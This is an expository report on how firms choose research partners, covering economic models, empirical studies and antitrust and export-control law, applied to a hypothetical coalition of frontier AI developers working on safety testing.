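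Their equation relates a firm's output to its partners' total output, its competitors' total output and its own past research. Simple correlations would be misleading, because a boom can raise everyone's sales at once. They therefore used variation in research tax credits across firms and years. These credits change how much a firm's partners spend on research but should not otherwise affect the firm. They also controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes common to all firms in a given year.

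| Method | Effect of partners' output (standard error) | Effect of competitors' output (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Past research, no control for lasting differences between firms | −0.0118 (0.0075) | −0.0114 (0.0015) |
| Past research, all controls | 0.0106 (0.0051) | −0.0189 (0.0028) |
| Tax credits, all controls | 0.0128 (0.0069) | −0.0156 (0.0076) |

In the second row, a firm's sales rise by about $1.1 million when a partner's sales rise by $100 million, and fall by about $1.9 million when a competitor's sales rise by the same amount. If the partner is also a competitor, the net effect is a loss of about $0.8 million, or $0.3 million in the third row. Given the standard errors, the true net effect could be a gain or a loss. Partnership still seems to offset part of the harm from a stronger rival, which would help explain why competitors work together.

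The benefit from partners is less certain than the harm from competitors. The benefit appears only after König and colleagues control for lasting differences between firms, and the estimate based on tax credits is not quite twice its standard error. Because firms may also form alliances when they expect to grow, König and colleagues also predicted partnerships from past collaborations, similar patents and location, and built their instruments from those predictions instead of the actual alliances.

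König and colleagues take the network as given, so they don't test whether firms form too many links. But real networks are far from complete. The 1,186 firms could have formed about 700,000 partnerships, and the data contain 1,010. Most of those pairs had little reason to work together, and the study could match only about a quarter of the firms in the alliance databases to company accounts. Still, the small number of links suggests that partnerships are costly or that many firms have little to learn from each other.

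König and Rogers (2023), in *Endogenous technology cycles in dynamic R&D networks*, followed a large R&D network over several decades and found that the intensity of collaboration rose and fell in cycles. The network at any one date may therefore be a poor guide to where it will settle.

More recently, Hsieh, König and Liu (2025), in *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks*, estimate a model in which firms choose both their partners and how much research to do. They use it to compare ways of subsidising collaboration, and find that supporting specific partnerships can be more effective than supporting all of them equally, with a welfare gain of up to five times the cost of the subsidy.

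This fits the theory, in which some links help society and others mainly reduce research or weaken a competitor. But the figure comes from simulating policies in an estimated model, not from observing a real subsidy.

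## Do leading firms ally with weaker ones?

When two unequal firms share their research, the weaker one usually gains more. In the equal-firm network model, every pair of competitors ends up linked. Heydari and colleagues examine how this result changes when firms differ in research ability. The best firms pay ce² to lower their unit cost by e, as before, while a firm with research productivity θ, between 0 and 1, pays ce²/θ². A firm with θ = 0.5 therefore pays four times as much as the best firms for the same reduction.

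If a strong firm and a weak firm are partners and have the same other partners, both can use the same research, so they have the same unit cost and sell the same amount at the same price. But the strong firm does more of the research. At θ = 0.5, it does four times as much as the weak firm and spends four times as much, so it earns a lower profit. If the two are not partners, the strong firm earns the higher profit.

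Heydari and colleagues prove both results for any number of firms. A link that helps the strong firm must therefore also help the weak one. The reverse need not hold, so whether the link lasts depends on the strong firm.

### How weak can a partner be?

A link gives the strong firm its partner's research, but it also gives a competitor the strong firm's own. In an industry of n firms, suppose the strong firm's research lowers unit costs by x and the weak firm's by y. If the two share their results without changing how much research they do, the strong firm's output changes by

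(ny − x) / (n + 1)

The weak firm's research therefore has to be worth more than 1/n of the strong firm's, where n is the number of firms. When all firms are linked, a weak firm does θ² times as much research as a strong one, so the threshold is near θ = 1/√n, or 0.5 for four firms and 0.32 for ten.

Firms also adjust their research when they gain or lose a partner. The full model gives about 0.49 for four firms and 0.28 for ten, with equal numbers of strong and weak firms and research costs set as in the simulations of Heydari and colleagues.

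A strong firm can therefore accept weaker partners in a larger industry. In Bloch's model, by contrast, a larger industry makes members less willing to admit the last firm. The results differ because a link gives the partner only one firm's research, rather than a whole club's, and the partner takes its extra sales from many rivals.

### Strong with strong, weak with weak

Heydari and colleagues prove that, for any number of firms, the complete network is stable if every firm's productivity is above one threshold and unstable if any firm's falls below another. They could not prove in general which networks replace it, so they checked all 64 possible networks of two strong and two weak firms by computer.

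They find that when the gap is large, firms link only with others of their own type, strong or weak. The table shows why, using c = 3.52 and A = 100.

| Weak firms' productivity θ | Strong firm's profit, complete network | Its profit after dropping a weak partner | Strong firm's profit, clustered network | Its profit after adding a weak partner | Which of the two is stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
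| 0.3 | 416 | 425 | 556 | 523 | Clustered |
| 0.55 | 420 | 416 | 527 | 517 | Both |
| 0.8 | 427 | 401 | 475 | 507 | Complete |

At this research cost, the complete network is stable when θ is above about 0.49, and the clustered network is stable when θ is below about 0.62. Between those values both are stable, so the outcome may depend on which partnerships formed first. More expensive research lowers both thresholds. For some values a third network is also stable, in which one strong firm works with everyone and the other works only with that firm.

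Strong firms earn more in the clustered network in all three rows. At θ = 0.8 they still end up in the complete network, because each can gain by taking on a weak partner if the others do not.

The clustered network also produces higher total welfare in this example. As a result, if θ rises from 0.45 to 0.65 and the firms switch to the complete network, total welfare falls by 1.4%, even though the weak firms have become better at research. In the complete network, each firm has more partners and does less research of its own. Heydari and colleagues find a similar drop in simulations of six firms.

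In simulations of ten firms with θ = 0.1, replacing weak firms with strong ones also eventually lowers welfare if the firms stay clustered. The strong firms then each have more partners and again do less research. These welfare results come only from simulations, so they might not hold for other kinds of demand or research costs.

### Can the weaker firm pay for access?

In Heydari and colleagues' model, firms cannot pay each other. At θ = 0.3, a strong firm in the clustered network would lose 33 by adding a weak partner, but the weak firm would gain 104, so it could pay the strong firm to accept the link and still be better off. Clustering may therefore break down where firms can bargain.

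Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000), in *Strategic Choice of Partners*, describe a case in which no payment is large enough to bring about a joint venture. The two firms are equally good at research but start with different production costs. The low-cost firm sells more, so each reduction in its unit cost is worth more to it. It therefore does more research than its rival and increases its lead. A joint venture would lower both firms' costs by the same amount, so the lead would not grow.

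For example, suppose the price is 100 minus total output and lowering a firm's unit cost by x costs 2x². In a joint venture, the two firms pay this once and both of their unit costs fall by x.

| Initial unit costs | Profits with separate research | Combined profit, separate research | Combined profit, joint research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 45 | 700 and 175 | 875 | 950 |
| 30 and 50 | 1,094 and 44 | 1,138 | 1,100 |

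In the first row, the larger firm would still earn 700 if the two firms split the research bill evenly, so it gains from the venture only if the smaller firm pays more than half. In the second row, the larger firm earns 1,094 alone and would earn only 1,056 in the venture even if the smaller firm paid the whole bill.

Röller and colleagues prove that no research joint venture forms when the initial cost gap between the firms is large enough. The firms' combined profits are higher when the lower-cost firm makes most of the output, and a venture limits how much output shifts to that firm. Buyers do not necessarily lose when no venture forms, since in both rows of this example they pay 55 with or without one.

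A leader can also sell access to its research methods without getting any research in return. *Bargaining over R&D Technology in Open Innovation* (Lee and Jindapon, 2024) models firms competing for a single prize, such as a patent. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort. One firm has lower research costs than the rest and can license its methods to any number of rivals. A licensee may pay a fixed fee, a share of the prize if it wins, or both.

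The table applies their formulas to a leader and four weaker firms competing for a prize of 100. The weaker firms' research costs are twice the leader's.

| Arrangement | Leader's expected profit | Each licensee's | Each other firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licences | 30.9 | – | 1.2 |
| One licensee, equal bargaining power | 39.8 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Four licensees, equal bargaining power | 38.8 | 2.6 | – |
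| One licensee, leader sets the terms | 48.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Four licensees, leader sets the terms | 70.4 | 1.2 | – |

In an industry of five firms, the leader does best with one licensee if the parties to the licence have equal bargaining power. The other three firms cannot compete with two low-cost rivals, so they drop out. If the leader can dictate terms, it licenses all four rivals and takes nearly all the gain. Lee and Jindapon prove that this pattern holds for any industry of five or more firms where the rivals' costs are at least double the leader's. With three or four firms, the leader licenses every rival under either bargaining arrangement.

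Payments work in a patent race because the prize is worth the same whichever firm wins it. In Röller and colleagues' model, by contrast, a stronger rival takes sales from the low-cost producer and lowers the industry's total profit. A leader may therefore be more willing to help weaker firms in a patent race than in an established product market.

### Different skills

A firm that does less research may still be a useful partner if it knows different things. *R&D networks with heterogenous firms* (Zirulia, 2005) divides equally capable firms into two groups with different specialties. Firms with the same specialty tend to try the same things, so they can use less of each other's research.

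Suppose firm 1 has one specialty and firms 2 and 3 have the other. Partners can use 80% of each other's research if their specialties differ and 20% if they are the same. With A = 100 and c = 1, Zirulia's equations give the following profits:

| Links | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three linked | 1,318 | 677 | 677 |
| Firms 1 and 2 only | 1,660 | 1,660 | 2 |

Both networks are pairwise stable, but if all three firms are linked, firms 1 and 2 would gain if they both dropped firm 3. Zirulia finds that for most values of the two shares, a pair with different specialties is the only arrangement that no group of firms would want to change. A pair with the same specialty is never stable under this stricter test, because either firm would rather work with firm 1.

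Having a rare skill therefore makes a firm an attractive partner. Only some pairwise stable networks leave out firm 1, and only when the specialties differ little and firms can use most of each other's research. Zirulia finds that with four firms, two in each group, the complete network is the only stable network in which every firm has the same pattern of links. Even then, three of the firms would usually gain by dropping the fourth together.

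Because Zirulia's firms are equally good at research, these results do not show that a leader would accept a much weaker partner. The earlier output formula helps here. If the strong firm can use a share u of its partner's research and the partner can use a share v of the strong firm's, the strong firm's output rises when

nuy > vx

If the share of the other's research that each firm can use falls by half, the condition for a leader to accept a weak partner stays the same. Different skills therefore make a weak firm acceptable only if the leader can use a larger share of the partner's research than the partner can use of the leader's. For example, in an industry of four firms, one that does an eighth as much research as the leader would normally be a poor partner. It becomes a good one if the leader can use all of its research while it can use less than half of the leader's. A small firm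 with a specialised technique might fit if it lacks the background to apply most of what the leader knows.

Complementary skills seem to be a common reason for alliances. In data Zirulia cites on alliances formed in the 1980s, they were a key motive for 35% of those in biotechnology, 38% in software and 41% in industrial automation. These figures don't measure how strong the partners were, so we can't use them to work out how often leaders chose weaker firms.

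### When the leader cannot refuse

Under open membership, a leader cannot exclude weaker firms but can decline to join. In Belleflamme's four-firm example, the firm that gained least from each additional member stayed out. In his model, a coalition of all n firms is stable only if n times the smallest saving per member is at least the average saving of the other firms. With savings of 1, 3, 5 and 6, the four-firm coalition is unstable because four times the smallest saving is 4, which is below the others' average of 4.67.

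The condition is easier to meet in a large industry, where each firm would give up more shared know-how by staying out. With ten firms, the one that benefits least needs to save only a tenth as much per member as the others do on average.

The leading firm may well benefit least from an alliance if it already knows most of what the others would contribute. It could therefore stay out of an alliance that any firm is free to join.

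Belleflamme also considers firms that can join either of two associations and differ in which one suits them better. He proves that at least one division of the firms is stable even if several can move together, counting only joint moves that none of the movers would then abandon. If both associations form, every member of an association prefers it more strongly than any firm outside it does. Firms can thus sort themselves into groups even when the associations can't refuse anyone, though here they sort by preference rather than research ability.

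### Do firms choose partners of similar size?

Röller and colleagues tested their model on 174 research joint ventures that American companies registered with the government between 1988 and 1994. Company data were available for 445 members of these ventures. They compared 20,942 pairs of firms, of which 502 (2.4%) belonged to the same venture.

The measure of size difference is the gap between two firms' assets as a share of the larger firm's assets, divided by the logarithm of the number of members in the venture. For firms that were not in a venture together, the measure uses the average size of the other ventures those firms had joined. The analysis also controls for industry, the number of members, other ventures, and the expected effect of a venture on research spending.

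The estimated effect of a size difference is −0.114, with a standard error of 0.033. An increase of 0.1 in the measure of size difference lowers the chance that two firms are in the same venture by about 1.1 percentage points, nearly half of the 2.4% average. The model predicts this pattern if large firms avoid small rivals.

Part of the estimate may come from how the measure is constructed. A venture with 20 members produces 190 pairs, while one with three members produces three, so most pairs in the same venture come from large ventures. Dividing by the number of members then makes the firms in these pairs look more alike in size. Controlling for the number of members may not fully remove this effect.

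The sample also contains few small firms, because they are less likely to register a venture or appear in the company data. Röller and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since size matters even among fairly large firms.

A bigger problem is that about 81% of the pairs consist of firms from different broad industries, such as oil extraction and industrial machinery. Most of these firms probably did not compete with each other, so a large firm would have had little reason to exclude a small one to protect its sales. Firms of similar size may work together for other reasons, such as being able to contribute similar amounts. Comparing direct competitors would test the model better, but too few ventures formed in any single industry for Röller and colleagues to study each industry separately.

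## When does competition law limit or require admission?

Competition law can object to a research alliance because it has too many members or too few. If every firm capable of a line of research joins the same venture, no firm is left to try a different approach or to finish before the venture does. The US Department of Justice took this view in a 1985 statement, quoted by Röller and colleagues, that research ventures rarely cause concern unless their membership is "over-inclusive". Röller and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an exclusive alliance disadvantages the firms it refuses and gives its members more market power.

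A venture that admits everyone to avoid the second complaint may therefore invite the first.

### What the US research statute gives

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they promote it. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

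Congress softened these rules for joint research in 1984, in what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a research venture that fits the Act's definition. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct that the notice covers. The government publishes a summary of each notice, and Röller and colleagues drew their data from these summaries.

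The Act does not exempt members from competition law, so the government, competitors and customers can still sue. It gives outsiders no right to join, and it lets members keep their results to themselves.

It also excludes some conduct from its definition of a venture. Members get no protection for exchanging information on prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't require, or for restricting one another's other research unless this is needed to protect the venture's secrets. An agreement to stop working on something would therefore not qualify, although an agreement to study a problem together can.

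### When must members admit a rival?

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the venture was a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, and its members could not pass its news on to non-members. The board could simply elect an applicant that had no competitor among the members. If a competitor objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of the total that members in its field had paid the agency since 1900. In New York that came to more than $1 million.

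The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to three, even though newspapers could buy news elsewhere. The agency could still choose its members, but it could no longer count competition with an existing member against an applicant.

Yi connects the case with the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a venture must open itself to rivals if it controls something they need to compete. The doctrine goes back to a 1912 case about railways that jointly controlled the terminals and bridges at St. Louis. Its legal standing is uncertain, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2004 that it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it.

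The Supreme Court narrowed the duty to admit in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops ran a purchasing cooperative that paid its profits back to members. It expelled Pacific without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits. A lower court had called the expulsion a *per se* illegal boycott. The Court disagreed, holding that a plaintiff must first show that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential to competition. Otherwise the rule of reason applies, since a cooperative needs reasonable rules to function.

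Visa won on similar grounds. Its bylaws barred banks that issued competing cards, including American Express and Discover but not MasterCard. Dean Witter, the company behind Discover, sued after Visa refused it membership. According to Yi, Visa argued that it had to protect its past investment in the network and that admitting Dean Witter would weaken competition between Visa and Discover. The second defence uses the over-inclusion argument to justify a refusal. Dean Witter won in the district court, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 1994 because it found that Visa lacked the market power to do substantial harm.

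Yi cites an objection by the economists Dennis Carlton and Steven Salop, who argue that the court looked at the market power of individual members when it should have looked at what they could do together. In the earlier five-firm example with A = 20, each of the four members has 23% of sales, which would rarely concern a court, but together they have 92%.

Visa lost a different case in 2003, when another appeals court upheld a ruling against Visa and MasterCard for forbidding their member banks to issue American Express or Discover cards. Rules that stop members from dealing with an outsider seem harder to defend than a refusal to admit the outsider. The Associated Press had restricted both admission and its members' dealings with outsiders.

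### The missing American guidelines

For many years firms could also consult guidelines on competitor collaborations that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2000. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a venture. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered research ventures if at least three other independent efforts had the resources and incentive to do closely competing research. TechFreedom (2026), a policy group, called the research zone "comparatively narrow, static, and under-theorized". Ventures outside the zones were not presumed illegal, but they had less assurance of avoiding a challenge.

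The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* notes that the agencies told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November.

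In the meantime, firms can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the agencies said that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if firms design the exchange properly.

### Europe and China

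The European Union exempts categories of research agreements in advance. Under Regulation 2023/1066, competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25%. The exemption lasts for the period of joint research and, if they also exploit the results together, for seven years after the first sale.

All members must have full access to the final results, both for further research and for use in their own products, although some, such as universities and contract researchers, can agree to use the results only for research. Only members have this right of access, so a rejected applicant cannot invoke it. The regulation also excludes agreements that prevent members from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work is over.

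A venture above 25% is not automatically illegal, but its members have to assess for themselves whether the benefits outweigh the harm and whether buyers get a fair share of them. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, members of a research venture should consider whether enough competing efforts would remain. The guidelines are stricter about admission when firms set standards. A standard-setting body is normally safe if any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and outsiders can get access to it on fair terms.

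China's Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products (Article 17). Article 20 can exempt agreements made to improve technology or develop new products. The firms must prove that the agreement will not seriously restrict competition and that consumers will share in the benefits.

### Would an AI safety coalition be lawful?

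No court had answered this by late 2026, and the answer depends on what the coalition does. Suppose all the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, agree to test one another's models for dangerous behaviour and share what they find. In the United States, much of this work would probably count as joint research under the 1984 Act. The coalition would have failed the old safety-zone test if fewer than three outside groups could do comparable work. But if members remain free to run their own safety research and work with outsiders, much of the concern about including too many firms goes away.

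In the European Union, such a coalition would almost certainly hold more than 25% of any market for frontier models, so its members would have to justify it on its own merits.

Safety research can also affect competition, though. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so developers that agreed to use only jointly approved methods could end up competing less on quality, even if none of them intended to.

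The European Commission has punished similar conduct. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes how carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. A coalition can more safely set a minimum standard that any member may exceed.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier. The 1984 Act would not protect such an agreement, because it would restrict members' own research. The EU treaty lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements, and China's law is just as explicit. In the United States, the main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, since the rule of reason does not allow firms to argue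 that competition itself is harmful.

Lawyers disagree about whether the same reasoning would defeat an agreement to pause AI development. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive. He thinks the developers should have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. Lawrence's argument seems stronger for a short delay tied to a specific danger than for a general agreement to slow down.

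One lawsuit may test the point. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four firms. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but say that the four may not agree to do so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement, because companies do not break the law merely by holding the same opinion or even by acting alike.

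Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a coalition's refusal to admit a developer would probably be lawful if the developer could still do its own testing and sell its models as before. The refusal would look more like *Associated Press* if large customers, insurers or regulators accepted only models that the coalition had approved, because a developer could then hardly compete without membership. The reason for the refusal also matters. A coalition that shares unpublished security flaws can sensibly require its members to keep them secret, but it would need to apply that requirement to existing members as well as to applicants.

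### Exemption or guidance?

Supporters of a change in the law argue that legal uncertainty alone discourages cooperation. Felstead (2025) makes this case for joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed safe harbours, which could follow Congress's existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include such protections in their new guidelines.

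The evidence that antitrust law limits cooperation among the developers is weak. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market, possibly because of antitrust concerns. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest rival. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards.

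The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, is about sharing information on security risks. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science bills, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a House proposal from June, would also have let companies coordinate delays to reduce security risks, which comes much closer to protecting an agreed slowdown.

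Even the Senate bill could affect competition. Its definition of unauthorised access includes distillation, which means systematically querying a model to reproduce its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports a targeted exemption partly because distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. Blocking distillation may well protect security, but it also keeps a rival's costs high, just as refusing an applicant does in Yi's venture.

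Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the reactions from September 2026:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.
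- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that real safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and David Sacks, a White House adviser, described it as a pretext for a cartel. The companies' position is also not entirely consistent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies need not wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

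Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that agencies lack the expertise to trade competition against safety and, after *Professional Engineers*, lack clear authority to do so.

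Guidance shows firms what the agencies intend to do, and courts may find it persuasive, but it cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. Only Congress can remove that risk. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had approved the slowdown in writing.

### Mandated access and the incentive to invest

The law requires admission much less often than Yi's model implies it should. In the model, any refusal does harm, but a court also looks for market power or control of something essential. The main argument for this caution, which Yi's model leaves out, is Visa's defence that it had to protect its investment.

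In a slightly modified version of the model, five firms start with no know-how and A = 20. Four of them consider a joint project that would cost each of them 8 and lower their unit costs by 4. The fifth firm contributes nothing. Without the project, each of the five firms earns 11.11.

| Rule on admission | Does the project go ahead? | Profit of each of the four | Profit of the fifth firm | Buyers' surplus |
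|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members can refuse | Yes | 13.78 | 0.44 | 186.9 |
| Free access for all | No | 11.11 | 11.11 | 138.9 |
| Access for a fee of 15 | Yes | 11.75 | 1.00 | 200.0 |

If the fifth firm could use the results for free, the four members would each earn only 8 after paying for the research, so they would not do it. Buyers would then be worse off than if the members shut the fifth firm out. With the right fee, the project goes ahead and every firm can use the results, which is best for buyers.

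But the fee has to be between about 12.4 and 15.6. Below that range the members would drop the project, and above it the fifth firm would rather stay out. A court that orders admission must therefore also set the fee, and the Supreme Court said in 2004 that judges are poorly suited to setting such terms. The *Associated Press* case shows why courts can't leave the fee to the members either.

The investment argument is weaker for know-how that firms would have produced anyway. AI developers look for flaws in their own models whether or not they expect to share them, so a duty to tell every rival about a new danger might not discourage much research, but a duty to share an expensive new safety method without a fee would be harder to justify.

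## How do national-security rules restrict foreign members?

A government can stop a coalition from admitting a foreign rival, even if the members want it to join. National-security rules limit who may join a publicly funded consortium, what researchers may share with foreigners, and which companies they may deal with.

Such limits sometimes benefit the existing members. In the five-firm know-how example, a government ban on the fifth firm joining would raise the other four firms' profits if all the products were identical, but lower them if the firms competed only weakly.

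### Who can join a publicly funded consortium?

Sematech began in 1987 with US government money because American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress*, Japanese chipmakers had outspent American ones on new plant and equipment by at least 15% every year since 1982, and by about 60% in 1988. Sematech therefore admitted only US companies. According to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), when the Japanese producer NEC tried to join in 1988, Sematech turned it away even though it had a factory in the United States.

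Sematech's restriction on foreign members lasted about a decade. In 1996 it started a separate programme, I300I, to develop equipment for larger silicon wafers. Seven foreign firms, including Samsung, Siemens, Philips and Taiwan Semiconductor, joined Sematech's ten members in the programme, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMATECH COO hopes to go global soon*. Federal funding ended the same year, and in 1998 Sematech opened its main work to foreign firms as International Sematech, though it still did not invite Japanese companies. Its chief executive, Mark Melliar-Smith, told Semiconductor Digest that working internationally was the cheapest way to keep improving productivity, and that admitting the European and Asian firms also helped US suppliers because those firms tended to buy American equipment.

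When Congress extended the 1984 research statute to production ventures in 1993, it protected them from triple damages only if their main facilities are in the United States and any foreign member comes from a country whose competition law treats American firms in such ventures as well as its own. FindLaw's *Application of section 4303 protections to production of products, processes, and services* gives the text. A production venture that fails these conditions is still legal. The conditions don't apply to ventures that only do research, so a safety research coalition would not lose its protection under the Act by having a Chinese member.

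The US government's current AI consortium, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is open to foreign applicants. Its members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST renames AI consortium, seeks new members*. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply. NIST encourages applications from abroad and lists no barred countries in its *AI Consortium FAQs*. However, it screens every applicant, and each member must sign a research agreement that names everyone taking part.

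A Chinese developer could therefore apply, but might not pass the screening. Federal law directs agencies to favour US-based businesses when they sign such agreements, and to consider whether a foreign applicant's government gives American organisations similar opportunities. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), any national-security research would take place in separate groups, and NIST alone would choose their participants.

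Public money can also restrict what a company does outside the funded project. Chipmakers that accept subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 may not do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that raises national-security concerns. These entities include companies under Chinese jurisdiction. A company that breaks the rule may have to repay its entire subsidy with interest, according to Crowell & Moring (2023).

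The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that the draft rule was broad enough to cover ordinary business activities. The government then exempted some of these, including work on international standards. But the final rule has no exemption for fundamental research, as Berkeley Lab's *Final rule on national security guardrails for CHIPS Act funding* points out, so it is stricter than the export rules. The final rule would matter mainly to an AI hardware coalition that wanted both subsidised chipmakers and Chinese firms as members.

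### When does sharing research count as an export?

US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, this counts as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A coalition of American firms may therefore need licences to share technology with some of its own researchers.

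Whether a coalition needs an export license to share research with a foreign member depends on the technology and the country. Most research on making AI models safer probably isn't on the control list. But researchers testing what a model can do may generate material that could be, such as unpublished methods for building hacking tools or detailed instructions for producing dangerous pathogens. The controls on hacking tools make an exception for disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack.

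The export rules do not cover published research. Research counts as published once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely, for instance on a public website. The rules also do not cover fundamental research if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted restrictions on doing so. A 1985 presidential directive set this policy on the grounds that American science depends on the free exchange of ideas. Keeping a paper from one foreign reader would also achieve little when everyone else can read it.

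A coalition that shares its results only with its members loses this exclusion. Secrecy gives outsiders a reason to join, as in the free-riding models, but it also means that the export rules apply if a member is foreign.

### Model weights and computing power

An AI model's weights are the trained parameters needed to run it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones were exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

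The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but the Bureau did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal also removed the separate category for model weights. Technology without a category of its own can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

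Even so, a US lab can't assume it may send closed weights to any Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which withdrew the old rule, also restricts computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts providing that much.

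According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licensing requirement can also apply when a data centre's non-Chinese customer uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A US lab that shared its model weights with a Chinese partner could therefore create a licensing problem for a foreign data centre it rents from.

It is unclear whether the whole rule will survive a legal challenge. The Bureau previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules, and supported a bill to change this. The bill has not passed, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau has the authority to act without it.

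### The Entity List and standards bodies

The Entity List names companies and institutions that the US government considers a security risk. Anyone who wants to send them technology covered by the export rules needs a licence, often even for technology that other Chinese companies can receive without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The government added the AI developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

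In standards bodies, engineers from rival companies discuss unpublished technology to agree on a common design. After Huawei was listed, American companies were unsure whether they could speak freely with its engineers in the room, and some held back, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In June 2020 the Bureau allowed US companies to share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard. It extended the exception to all listed companies in 2022, added some software and encryption technology, and revised the terms again in 2024.

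An AI safety coalition could use the exception to write a testing standard with Zhipu, as long as the members intended to publish it. The exception would not cover developing products together or exchanging secret test results for the members' own use.

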